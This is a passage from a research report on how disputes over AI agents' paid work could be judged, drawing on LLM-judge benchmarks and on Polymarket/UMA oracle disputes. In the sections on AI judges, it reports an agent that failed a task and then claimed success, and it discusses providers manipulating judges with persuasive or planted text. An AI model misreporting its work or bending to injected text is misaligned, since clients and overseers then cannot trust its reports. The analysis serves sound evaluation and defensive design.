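A system that settled only the questions in the upper left cell would decide 47 percent of cases, with 12 errors, and send the rest to people. If it settled every unanimous case, it would cover 82 percent, but its accuracy would fall to 88.3 percent. Kota chose the confidence threshold and measured its accuracy on the same questions, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. Weighted voting was right on 92.9 percent of sports questions but only 58 percent of questions about companies, and a web shop has no equivalent of a sports match's official score.

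Sending cases to people when the AI judges disagree works because honest mistakes tend to produce disagreement. A dishonest provider would search for bad work that every model passes confidently, since no person would then review it. A marketplace can make this riskier by also sending people a random share of the unanimous verdicts.

### Agents on websites and phones

The best evidence on how well AI judges would settle disputes over agents' work comes from studies that compare their verdicts with experts' verdicts or test results. These studies need to report both the share of bad work that the judge accepts (false acceptance), which harms the client, and the share of good work that it rejects (false rejection), which harms the provider.

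AI judges did poorly on the first large benchmark, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), in which experts labeled 1,302 runs of agents using websites. For each of the 12 judges tested, at least 30 percent of the runs it approved had failed. In one run, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal only put it in the cart, but the judge described it as purchased. The websites' own rule-based checks made fewer false approvals but missed 44 percent of the successful runs, for example when an agent answered in a full sentence and the rule accepted only a name.

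*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) repeated the test with newer judges on 292 of the trajectories. General-purpose language models approved less bad work than the earlier judges but refused more good work, between 35 and 65 percent of it. Kev-4B, a small specialized model, was more lenient. The table gives rates calculated from the published results and also includes three of the 30 judges that Wang and colleagues tried on phone tasks.

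| Judge | Work | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Websites | 2–9% | 35–65% |
| Kev-4B | Websites | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain prompt | Phones | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, all screenshots | Phones | 40% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly text | Phones | 7% | 33% |

The last two judges have similar overall accuracy, 80 and 79 percent, but a provider would much prefer Qwen and a client would much prefer Claude. The choice of judge therefore affects the price of a job as much as the burden of proof does. Wang and colleagues also found that the cases most methods got wrong differed by model. With GPT-5-mini, these were mostly good runs that the judges rejected, and with Qwen, mostly bad runs that they accepted. There were 48 such cases for GPT-5-mini and 78 for Qwen, but only 22 were in both groups, so a panel that mixes the two models should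 avoid some errors.

### Code that looks right

AI judges do worse on code when they can't run it. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three models the description of a software problem and an agent's proposed fix, then compared their verdicts with the results of the project's tests. The data cover 35 agents and 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The last two columns apply the median error rates to the bonded claim on the web shop, with a $1,000 payment, $500 bonds and a client who always challenges.

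| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Honest provider earns | Cheating provider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | $682 | $650 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | $621 | $655 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | $462 | $200 |

Under these rules, honest work pays better only if the two error rates add up to less than about 77 percent. GPT-5 mini's total is above that limit, and Gemini's is barely below it. The comparison assumes that the cheat's work is as convincing as a capable agent's failed attempt and costs nothing to produce. A lazier cheat would do worse, since the judges rejected all 271 empty submissions.

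The tests contain errors, as OpenAI's audit showed, so Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of the fixes using the maintainers' own solution for reference. Its verdicts differed from the test results for 23 percent of the fixes that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, and for 49 percent of those that had passed but that most judges had rejected. Adjusting for this lowered the average false acceptance rate by only two to four percentage points, so faulty tests don't seem to explain most false acceptances.

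On the same problems, the judges accepted failed work from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed work from the other half. If this pattern holds, a marketplace will get fewer bad deliveries as its providers improve, but its judge will miss a larger share of them.

### How explicit criteria change the result

AI judges agree with people much more often when they have a written rubric. In *iPrefBench* (2026), an AI judge applied a detailed rubric to 100 trajectories of phone agents and reached the same verdict as a human annotator on 97 percent of them. The tasks differ from those above, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a similar system for fixes to Google's code. A model drafts a rubric for each bug, two experts correct it, and another model applies it. On the 70 percent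 of fixes where the human raters all agreed, the judge found 94 percent of the valid fixes, but one in five of those it approved was invalid. Its verdicts matched people's less well on the other 30 percent, where the raters disagreed, and those are the cases most likely to reach arbitration.

Rubrics help less with long records. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with three annotators on 200 cases. The judges did well on narrow questions, such as which files a coding agent had read, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions from start to finish. The parties can reduce this problem by asking the judge about one requirement at a time and pointing it to the relevant part of the log.

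Even a strict reading of the rules can cause a dispute. Li also tested judges on conversations between customers and AI agents for airlines and shops. GPT-6 Sol rejected 79 percent of the successful ones. In nearly a third of its rejections of successful work by one agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it cited a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The agent did this constantly, but the benchmark's reference answer depends only on whether the booking or order ended up right. A contract should therefore specify which breaches of procedure lose the provider its payment.

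### Verdicts that flip

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same evidence. A developer in the *RFC* discussion used one to decide whether to accept deliveries and saw about 4 percent of verdicts change when it ran again. These were mostly cases in which the provider had partly met a requirement, which are also the most likely to end in a dispute. In Li's study, 8 to 12 percent of verdicts on code fixes changed when the judges saw the same fixes again later.

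Setting the model's temperature (how randomly it chooses words) to zero doesn't fully prevent this. Another commenter explained that hosted models process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the rounding, much as a different chip would. Some software prevents this, but the commenter said it reduces the system's throughput by 34 to over 60 percent.

Repeated runs can at least help identify unstable cases. Suppose the contract accepts a verdict only if all five runs agree. If each run is a coin toss, all five agree 6 percent of the time, so the other 94 percent of these cases go to a person or fall under the default rule. If the judge passes good work 95 percent of the time, about 77 percent of that work passes directly. Accepting a four-to-one split raises this to 98 percent, but it also means accepting a verdict in 38 percent of the coin-toss cases.

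The developer recommended this over relying on the judge's stated confidence, which had been 0.9 on items where the verdict changed in the next run. Kota's results suggest that confidence is useful when several models agree, but it did not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones when the models disagreed.

A model's verdicts can be consistent and still wrong, and rerunning it can't correct a mistake it makes every time. In the table of disputed markets, GPT-4o Search Preview gave the same answer in all three runs far more often than GPT-4o did, but agreed with the final results less often.

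### Favoritism and persuasion

Evidence is mixed on whether a judge favors work from a provider that uses the same model. In Li's reanalysis of the verdicts on websites, a Claude judge passed Claude's failed runs 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge passed Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. In the customer-service conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 was far more lenient toward Claude's failures than toward GPT-4o's, but so were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which suggests that Claude's failures looked more convincing. Choosing a judge from a different model family is an easy precaution against favoritism, but it won't remove the larger effect of convincing failures.

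Providers can also write their submissions to sway the judge. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim. Li tested this risk in a randomized experiment in which each judge saw the code alone, with the agent's own closing message, or with the agent's message about another problem. The agent's own message changed the false acceptance rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The experiment used ordinary messages and didn't test text written to manipulate the judge. Judges may also be easier to mislead when they can't check a claim against the work itself.

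Planted web pages could also mislead a judge. Kota's three models read the same sources, so one such page could mislead them all, and Kota didn't test how well they would resist it. The judge should treat everything the parties submit as evidence, never as instructions, and should be able to inspect the original work. For the web shop, the most useful safeguard would be to have the judge make the test purchase itself. *AJ-Bench* tests judges that can investigate in this way.

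Adding judges helps in some settings. For the customer-service conversations, requiring three of four models to accept brought the measured difference between two agents to within 2.7 points of the true difference for airlines and 0.5 points for shops. For code, a majority vote of three models was no more accurate at comparing two agents than a single judge, because the models tended to err in the same direction.

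A marketplace also needs to retest its judge on a sample of checked work from each new generation of agents. When Li used a judge's error rates on one version of a coding agent to correct the judge's verdicts on the next version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association uses AI in real disputes but leaves the decision to a person. The association and its international division announced their AI arbitrator in September 2025 and opened it to cases that November (AAA-ICDR, 2025). It handles two-party construction disputes that rest on documents alone. According to Mayer Brown (2025), its use is voluntary, and the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

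AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes a procedure in which the parties submit their documents and check the AI's summaries. The AI then identifies the issues and writes an analysis, which the parties can also correct. A human arbitrator reviews everything and issues the award. These checks let both sides catch a missing document before anyone decides, which would have helped with some of Kota's errors.

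The association puts the savings at 35 to 45 percent of the cost and 20 to 25 percent of the time. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports a projection of 30 to 45 days to an award, compared with 60 to 75 for a typical small case, which would be a considerably larger time saving than the trials showed. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* treats the savings as expectations and notes that the tool excludes cases with oral hearings or complicated facts. None of these figures measures whether the awards are right. Human review may also catch fewer errors than hoped. Kota cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice, whether or not it was correct.

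A month-long procedure is probably too slow for a $1,000 web shop, and an ERC-8183 job could expire before the procedure ends. The division of work could still suit larger orders, especially if the parties reserve human review for requirements on which the models' verdicts differ.

### UMA's Truth Bot

UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot works without a person handling each case. As Kota describes it, a router sends questions with structured data to a program that looks up the answer, and open-ended questions to a model with web search. An overseer then compares the result with current prices on Polymarket. The bot can also answer "too early", an option that Kota's own models lacked. Each resolution costs about half a cent. Kota reports that the bot is about 78 percent accurate overall and up to 95 percent accurate on objective events, though the paper's introduction gives an overall figure of about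 90 percent.

Even 95 percent accuracy is too low for a bot that has to stake money on its answers. With the $2 reward and $750 bond in Polymarket Guide's example, it would lose about $36 per proposal on average if somebody challenged every wrong answer. At 97.9 percent, the accuracy of Kota's confident, unanimous verdicts, it would still lose about $14. Such a bot is more useful for deciding which claims deserve a closer look. In an agents' marketplace it would also have less information, because no traders set a price on whether the web shop works.

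## Documented failures, manipulation and conflicts of interest

Most of the well-documented cases come from Polymarket and UMA, because journalists can search their bets and votes on a public ledger. UMA's voters have decided several of Polymarket's larger markets in ways that many traders consider plainly wrong, even though thousands of people watch those markets.

| Question | Reported trading | What people disputed | Result |
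|---|---|---|---|
| Will Ukraine agree to Trump's mineral deal? (March 2025) | $7 million | Whether an agreement existed yet | Yes |
| Will Ukraine's president wear a suit? (mid-2025) | $237 million | Whether a black jacket and trousers were a suit | No |
| Will Trump talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026? | $12 million | Whether Trump's own word was enough | No |
| Will Strategy sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026? | $60 million to $175 million | Whether the public had to know by the deadline | No |
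| Will the US and Iran make permanent peace? (June 2026) | Nearly $480 million | Whether a 60-day arrangement counted | Yes |

Trading volume counts a share every time it changes hands, so less money depended on each verdict than the volume suggests. The cases are also harder than average. Oxford Law Blogs argues that many disputes that reach a vote, perhaps most, have no obvious answer for voters to converge on, because the parties would otherwise have settled to save the expense. These five cases therefore show ways that votes can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens.

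### A sale disclosed one day late

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is known for its large bitcoin holdings. On 1 June 2026 it reported to the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, for about $2.5 million. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Traders challenged two proposals to settle the question as "no", which sent it to a vote. Those who had bet on "yes" argued that under the rules only the date of the sale mattered. Polymarket posted a bulletin telling voters that neither the company, the ledger nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the period, and that later confirmation didn't count.

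Nobody doubted the sale itself. Polymarket had asked the same question with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December, and both of those markets paid out as "yes" without a dispute. Yet while the vote on the May market was pending, traders were betting on what the voters would do, and a "yes" share, which pays $1 if the answer is yes, cost 12 cents.

The "yes" side lost. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* reports that a trader says he lost $500,000, and treats the bulletin as a change to the rules after the fact. The analyst Eric Conner accused large token holders of exploiting ambiguous rules to save their own bets. That is an allegation about motives, and voters with no bets could have reached the same verdict by following the bulletin.

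The bonds did little to deter the dispute, because a bond that suits a small market is too small to matter much in a large one. One "yes" trader stood to collect about $200,000, so risking the usual $750 bond made sense if it raised the chance of winning by as little as 0.4 percentage points.

The same confusion could easily arise over the web shop. Suppose the order says checkout must work by Friday. The provider repairs it on Friday night, but the first successful test purchase is on Monday. The parties can avoid the argument by agreeing on one deadline for the work to meet the criteria and a later one for producing the evidence.

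### "Permanent" peace with Iran

The largest of the disputes was over what counted as a permanent end to the fighting between the US and Iran. 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* reports that any agreement between the two countries had to state that the fighting had ended or would permanently stop, and that a temporary ceasefire didn't qualify. Polymarket had some warning that such wording could lead to disputes. In April, bets on a ceasefire between the two countries, with more than $170 million in trading, had also been disputed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026).

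In mid-June the two governments announced an interim deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days. Somebody proposed "yes" as the outcome on the Sunday night, and the proposal was quickly challenged. Opponents said that nobody had signed anything and that 60 days was not permanent. Supporters cited the description of the deal by Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, as an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Traders could keep buying and selling while the voters deliberated. The bet stood at $345 million when Dina (2026) reported on the dispute in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*.

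The market paid out as "yes". NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) sets out the losing traders' case. They say the memorandum committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days, so it could not itself have been final. They add that the formal signing took place on 17 June, two days after the deadline of one of the main markets. One trader calculated that seven holders controlled more than half of the votes, although 565 voters took part. An analysis found at least three wallets that both bet on "yes" and voted for it. The traders suspect coordination, say Polymarket never answered their complaints, and plan to go to court.

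If the rules required a signature, the complaint about the date is probably stronger, since anyone can check the date. The argument about permanence is harder to decide, because a document can declare a permanent end to fighting and still leave the details to later talks, and many ceasefires declared permanent have failed.

The verdict is also hard to reconcile with the one on Strategy. Earlier that month, voters had refused to count a sale that became public a day late, but here they accepted a deal that, according to the losers, was formally signed two days after a deadline. Both verdicts may be defensible, because the two markets had different rules. However, a UMA vote comes without reasons, so nobody can learn from it how voters will interpret the next deadline. A marketplace that settles thousands of similar jobs would benefit from publishing reasons, because a provider who knows how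 past judges interpreted "by Friday" can plan for it or negotiate different wording.

### Clarifications that settle the vote

In *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's, Devor (2026) looks more closely at how voters decide. In a $12 million market, traders bet on whether Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. When a reporter asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the war with Iran, he said he had. Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one.

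On the evening of 29 March, the odds of "yes" rose to 96.5 percent without any new news, apparently because a voter with about a tenth of the votes had announced a "yes" vote in UMA's chat. Two days later, Polymarket said there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two men had spoken. Dozens of voters changed sides, and the market paid out as "no".

The 2025 market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit had gone similarly. He appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Polymarket said credible reporting had reached no consensus, and the vote was "no".

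This phrase about credible reporting changes the question from whether Trump spoke to Xi to whether a consensus of newspapers reported that he did, and somebody has to decide how many newspapers are enough. In practice, Polymarket's statements carried great weight. This is to be expected, because voters earn money by agreeing with each other, and a public announcement from the operator is the answer they can most easily expect each other to choose.

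On its website, Polymarket calls the token holders an impartial arbiter. Under its terms of use, quoted in *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026), the company isn't responsible for disputes over how contracts resolve. It can thus strongly influence a verdict without being responsible for it. An agents' marketplace could be in the same position with a worse conflict of interest. If it earns its fee only when a job is completed, it makes money each time it clarifies vague criteria in the provider's favor.

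### The Ukraine mineral deal

Voters do not always follow the operator. In March 2025, a $7 million market on Polymarket asked whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's proposed minerals deal. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that no mutual agreement existed and that Polymarket had published a clarification saying so. The vote still came out as "yes" after one large token holder backed that answer, reportedly casting about 25 percent of the votes through three wallets.

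Some people called this an attack on the oracle. Others who followed the vote thought the usual large voters had carelessly overlooked or ignored the clarification and backed the answer they expected to win.

The explanation is probably a mixture of the two. A verdict needs 65 percent of the staked tokens, so other voters must have supplied at least 40 percentage points. They may have been accomplices, or they may only have wanted to avoid a penalty. If a voter expects a quarter of the tokens to go to "yes" and believes that others expect it too, voting "yes" is the safest choice. One large holder can therefore sway many voters who have no interest in the result. To show that the holder meant to steal the market, the accusers would also need evidence of a motive, such as a large bet on "yes".

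DL News reports that one voter gave in to the pressure to conform and voted against his own belief. It also saw chat logs in which a token holder said prominent bettors often asked for votes that matched their bets. Two bettors DL News contacted denied sending such messages, and UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said his team knew of no participants who approached holders directly.

### Nine wallets

Bloomberg journalists examined more than 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years. According to CryptoRank's summary of their results, nine wallets held half of the voting power and were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they took part in. In April 2026, about 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in combined trading went to dispute. Some reposts of the story put that sum at $10 billion, which is hard to believe because ReadOn puts all Polymarket trading in the first three months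 of the year at $26.2 billion.

CryptoRank adds that this small group determined every April outcome, but the figures don't quite prove that. Large holders would also win nearly every vote if most disputes had an obvious answer, or if they read the chat and joined whichever side was ahead. A better test would use only disputes in which most other voters disagreed with them.

The nine wallets hold half of the votes, so they can easily block a verdict. If they agree on an answer, they need only another 15 percentage points to impose it. The wallets may also belong to fewer than nine people.

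UMA's low price makes this more worrying. Devor put it at 51 cents in May 2026, down 98 percent from its peak, which made all existing tokens worth about $46 million. If people stake 20 million tokens, as in the earlier example, the 13 million needed to force a verdict would cost $6.6 million at that price. Buying that many would drive the price up, but the Iran market alone had nearly $480 million in trading. The largest markets probably no longer meet UMA's condition that corruption must cost more than it earns.

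### Voters with bets

UMA's rules do not stop people from voting on markets in which they have money. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, compared UMA's voters with Polymarket's accounts. According to *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), the investigation found that at least 60 percent of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes. It also found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. ReadOn reports more than 300 such disputes over the past year.

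Devor found a much higher rate. In a random sample of 50 markets that UMA's voters had settled over four months, 36 had voters with active bets on the result, and all of those voters chose the outcome they had bet on. Chance can't explain the difference, because a sample of 50 would rarely miss the true share by more than about 13 percentage points. The two investigations covered different periods and may have used different tests for linking a wallet to a bet.

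The perfect match between bets and votes is weaker evidence of corruption than it looks, because someone who honestly believes the answer is "yes" will buy "yes" and vote "yes". Separating belief from self-interest would require comparing these voters with people who judged the same market without betting on it.

Polymarket replied to Devor that slashing strongly discourages voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever else the voter owns. UMA's penalty of 0.1 percent is too small to support this claim. A voter with $1 million staked risks $1,000. If the same voter has a bet that pays $200,000, voting for the bet is worthwhile when it raises the chance of winning by more than half a percentage point. For someone with $10,000 staked and a $1,000 web shop in dispute, the threshold is one percentage point.

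Lambur made a different argument, that the votes with a potential conflict were too few to change any of the results. That may well be true of the markets Devor asked about, but a voter can profit without changing the result. Trading continues during the vote, and the odds on Trump and Xi rose to 96.5 percent after one large voter announced a position. Anyone who had bought "yes" at a lower price beforehand could have sold at that peak and kept the profit even though the verdict was "no". Devor's account doesn't suggest that this voter did so. Agents' jobs offer less opportunity for this because people don't trade shares in the outcome, such as whether a web shop works.

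UMA.rocks, a startup that pools people's tokens and lets a committee vote with them, has cast about 8 percent of the votes in recent disputes. It dismissed a committee member known as Scout after allegations of manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but admitted to regularly betting on disputed contracts while voting on them. He defended this by arguing that the alternative to conflicted traders is "morons with no conflict of interest", and that people without a bet spend "five minutes max" on research.

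He is right about effort, since a big bet can justify a day of research and UMA's rewards rarely can. But a bet gives its owner a reason to learn the truth, not to report it. A trader who discovers that the bet is wrong can sell it and vote honestly, or keep it and vote for it anyway. Keeping it may pay better if enough other voters are in the same position.

### Refunds and lawsuits

People who lose money to a bad verdict have little recourse. Polymarket compensated traders after the baseball market paid out for the wrong team, and Devor describes another case where it refunded traders because it firmly believed UMA had got the answer wrong. After the mineral deal market, Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification but refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure". It promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat.

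Refunds are expensive because the operator has to pay them itself. Rahman and colleagues explain that every dollar a winning trader receives comes from a losing trader or from a fund set aside at the start. After the payout, the winners have that money. Polymarket could afford refunds for one baseball game, but it might struggle to refund the losers of a market like the one on Iran, where a wrong verdict would do the most damage.

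Refunds would be easier for an agent marketplace. If 1 percent of its $1,000 jobs ended in a wrong verdict, full compensation would cost an average of $10 per job, which the marketplace could charge as an insurance premium. It would still have to decide which complaints were justified, and a party who knew about the fund could deliberately lose a dispute against a second address they controlled, then claim compensation.

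Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported on 9 July that some traders had filed a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for establishing the truth can be manipulated. The traders will have to address the terms of use. Chepkova also explains that outsourcing disputes to UMA in 2022 strengthened Polymarket's case that it was a decentralized offshore system outside the reach of US regulators. The investor Nic Carter objected that Polymarket, not anonymous token holders, should be responsible for the decisions. An agents' marketplace that sends its disputes to an outside vote would raise the same question of responsibility for clients deciding whom to sue.

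### Planted evidence

Bettors have also tried to mislead the market before any vote. Rahman and colleagues reconstruct a $44 million market from October 2024 on whom an HBO documentary would name as Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of bitcoin. In the four days before the broadcast, someone circulated a partly blacked-out email that seemed to come from an HBO executive. Someone used a long-dormant social media account to announce that its owner had given the filmmakers an interview, and fake closing credits appeared with a tribute to one candidate. Prices barely moved, though they did respond to genuine clues, such as a CNN article that ruled out three candidates because the director had confronted his suspect in person.

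Traders did well here because many of them were looking at the same evidence, and anyone who exposed a forgery could profit immediately. In a dispute over the web shop, only one opponent and a few jurors with five minutes each would examine a forged recording. The client can partly make up for this by insisting on evidence that somebody else can reproduce, such as a test purchase on a fixed copy of the shop.

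The market also shows the value of planning for an unlisted result. The film named Peter Todd, who was not among the 15 candidates initially listed. The market would have had no correct answer if Polymarket had not included an "other" option. The equivalent in an agent's contract is a rule for partial or unexpected results, such as a shop that works on every phone but only in landscape mode.

### Moving the number itself

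Some systems try to avoid these problems by having a program read the answer from a source named in advance. Hyperliquid, a rival trading platform, launched markets in May 2026 that work this way. The computers that maintain its ledger run the program, and token holders have no vote. The Defiant presents this as a remedy for judges with a stake in the outcome. It would have prevented the argument in UMA's chat over the Strategy sale, but only if the rules had said whether the program should use the date of the sale or the date of the report.

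Automatic settlement can be manipulated too. Polymarket runs five-minute markets on whether the price of bitcoin will rise, and a program settles them from a price feed, without a vote. According to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026), researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University examined about 16,000 of these contracts over two months and found repeated bursts of bitcoin buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement. A trader who has bet on a rise can buy enough bitcoin to push the price high enough to win, collect on the bet, and then sell the bitcoin. The researchers estimate that this moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones.

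That is only $80 per contract, but nobody had to bribe a voter or win an argument. The oracle reported the price correctly, and moving that price had been profitable. The researchers blame the design of the contracts, in particular settlement on the price at the end of such a short window. Using an average price over several minutes would make manipulation more expensive. Clients who rely on automated tests face the same danger. If the contract measures the web shop's speed at noon on delivery day, the provider can rent a faster server for an hour. Measuring speed at random times over a week would make this trick more expensive.

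People can also disagree about an outcome when the market's rules name a source in advance. Another market is on whether any wallet that the analytics company Arkham attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto will become active by the end of 2026. The ledger is public and the rules specify Arkham's labels, but EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported in early December that two proposals to resolve the market as "yes" had been challenged and it was still unsettled.

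### Making money from bad wording

Some traders found a way to profit from Augur's rule that an invalid question paid all answers equally. In a market with two answers, each share in an invalid question paid 50 cents. A trader could look for a question with a hidden flaw, such as a closing date that fell before the event, and buy shares in the unlikely answer for 10 cents each. If reporters declared the question invalid, the trader made 40 cents on each share. Traders could also write the flawed question themselves and wait for others to bet on the likely answer.

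Augur's second version let people trade "invalid" as a separate answer, so others could tell from its high price that the wording was faulty. A web shop would have no such price, so the parties would have to find the flaw themselves.

The same incentive would arise in any contract that splits the escrow when its criteria prove too vague. By persuading the judge that "work on mobile" has no clear meaning, a provider who delivered a worthless template can gain $500, or a client who received a good shop can save $500. Whichever party expects to lose will therefore attack the wording, and a party who plans to cheat has a reason to keep it vague from the start. Placing the loss on whoever wrote the unclear term, as many courts do, would discourage this better than an equal split.

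### Reforms and their limits

Polymarket's list of approved proposers, adopted after a summer of growing complaints, is the reform with the best evidence behind it. Careless proposals became rarer, and a smaller share of proposals were disputed. The number of disputes still rose because Polymarket opened many more markets. Chepkova reports more than 1,150 disputed markets by mid-May 2026, already more than in all of 2025. According to Devor, 354 of Polymarket's questions went to a UMA vote in March, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Polymarket points out that only 0.21 percent of its markets reached a vote in the past 12 months.

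Better proposers could not have helped much with the five cases in the table. In most of them, informed people read the rules differently, and in the mineral deal case the voters overrode a reading that Polymarket had already published. The list restricts who may propose an answer but does not change who votes on it.

Reform of the vote itself has made less progress. UMA.rocks removed one committee member, but its decision binds nobody else. CryptoRank reports that Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, paused governance reforms it had promised. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements without giving details. An obvious step would be to ban people from voting on disputes in which they have an open bet, but they could easily evade the ban by using a second wallet.

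Polymarket's newer US platform does not use UMA. Its rival Kalshi has always decided disputes itself, under rules filed with a federal regulator. A Kalshi spokesperson told Devor that the company tries to avoid disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible scenario. When the operator decides disputes this way, traders can complain to a named company that a regulator oversees, but they have to trust it. The veteran trader Domer thinks neither company has solved the problem. For small jobs done by agents, an accountable operator with published rules may still be the better choice, particularly if it earns the same fee whoever wins the dispute.

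### The same causes in agents' jobs

The incidents have four main causes, and some of them had more than one.

| Cause | Incidents | In agents' jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear terms | Suit, Trump and Xi, Strategy, Iran, Augur's invalid markets | Likely to be more common |
| Bought or concentrated votes | Mineral deal (alleged), the nine wallets | Depends on whether token holders decide |
| Interested judges | UMA.rocks, 36 of the 50 votes that Devor sampled | Likely wherever judges are anonymous |
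| Absent challengers | The baseball market that paid out for the wrong team | Likely to be much more common |

Unclear terms are the failure most likely to recur. Even Polymarket's experienced question writers wrote questions that led to disputes over the words "suit" and "permanent". A client ordering a single web shop has less practice and writes a requirement like "work on mobile" in a hurry.

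Concentrated voting power matters only if the marketplace settles disputes by vote, and mostly to companies that run many agents. Nobody would spend $6.6 million to win one $1,000 dispute, but a company with thousands of jobs whose disputes would go to the same voters might find it worthwhile to own a large share of the token, and could call it an ordinary investment. None of the incidents above includes proof that anyone paid for a vote, so outright bribery remains mostly a theoretical danger.

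Drawing jurors at random would limit the harm from judges with conflicts of interest. A provider who owns 5 percent of the stake takes part in every UMA-style vote on its own work. If three jurors are drawn at random in proportion to stake, it gets at least one seat about 14 percent of the time and a majority less than 1 percent of the time. A contract can also exclude both parties' addresses, but it can't exclude a competitor who would like the provider to fail. In a specialized field such as payment software, many qualified jurors will work for competitors.

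The lack of challengers is the most serious of the four. Journalists learned about the votes on Strategy and Iran because hundreds of traders who had lost money examined the ledger and complained in public. A faulty web shop has only one client, and if that client's agent accepts the work without opening it on a phone, nobody files a dispute and the ledger records a successful job.

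## What disputes and appeals cost

A client who sees the checkout fail may still not complain, because a dispute can cost more than it recovers. Somebody has to pay the judges, both sides spend time on evidence, money is tied up until the verdict, and the verdict may be wrong. A procedure that makes sense for a $100,000 order can be far too expensive for a $20 one.

### The price of a verdict

UMA's *Approved Collateral Types* lists a "final fee" of $250 for disputes in dollar tokens, regardless of the amount at stake. According to UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, this fee is also the minimum bond for a request in the version of the oracle that Polymarket uses. A provider claiming payment for a $20 job would therefore have to post a bond of at least 12.5 times the job's price.

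The fee also reduces the challenger's prize. In UMA's newer version, a successful challenger receives half of the loser's bond. In the version Polymarket uses, the challenger receives half of the part of that bond above the final fee, so it wins nothing at the minimum bond. If Polymarket's usual $750 bond includes the fee, the prize is $250, not the $375 that Polymarket's description implies. A challenger with no bet on the market would then have to win 75 percent of its disputes to break even, rather than 67 percent. UMA recommends setting the bond above the fee in almost every case, but warns that a very high bond ties up honest proposers' money and may deter challengers.

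The $250 covers only a small part of the work in a vote. Polymarket Guide's *Solo Voting vs. Voting Pools* reports that each voting cycle usually includes at least four disputes and sometimes more than ten, with new ones nearly every day. If we assume that 500 people vote, a little below the turnout on the Iran market, and that each spends ten minutes at $30 an hour, the labor costs $2,500 per dispute. UMA rewards its voters mainly with newly issued tokens, so all token holders share this cost and the parties to the dispute barely notice it.

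Juries charge the parties more directly. At $25 each, the fee in the earlier Kleros example, panels of 3, 7, 15 and 31 jurors cost $75, $175, $375 and $775. A dispute that went through all four rounds would cost $1,400 in fees, more than the price of the web shop.

An AI judge's mistakes matter far more than its fee, which is about half a cent per question by Kota's figure for UMA's bot. One percentage point of accuracy is worth 20 cents in a $20 dispute, $10 in a $1,000 dispute and $1,000 in a $100,000 dispute. A human reviewer who charges $100 and is right five points more often is therefore worth hiring only in the third. Consulting people only when the models are unsure is still expensive. Kota's rule would send 53 percent of cases to people, so a $150 panel would add about $80 to the average dispute.

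### How long the money waits

Most Polymarket questions settle within hours. Nechepurenko reports that unchallenged answers settled a median of one and a half to ten minutes after the challenge window closed, depending on the contract version. After a first dispute, somebody typically proposed a new answer within 5 to 48 minutes. With two-hour windows, a market with a single dispute can therefore usually settle in about five hours.

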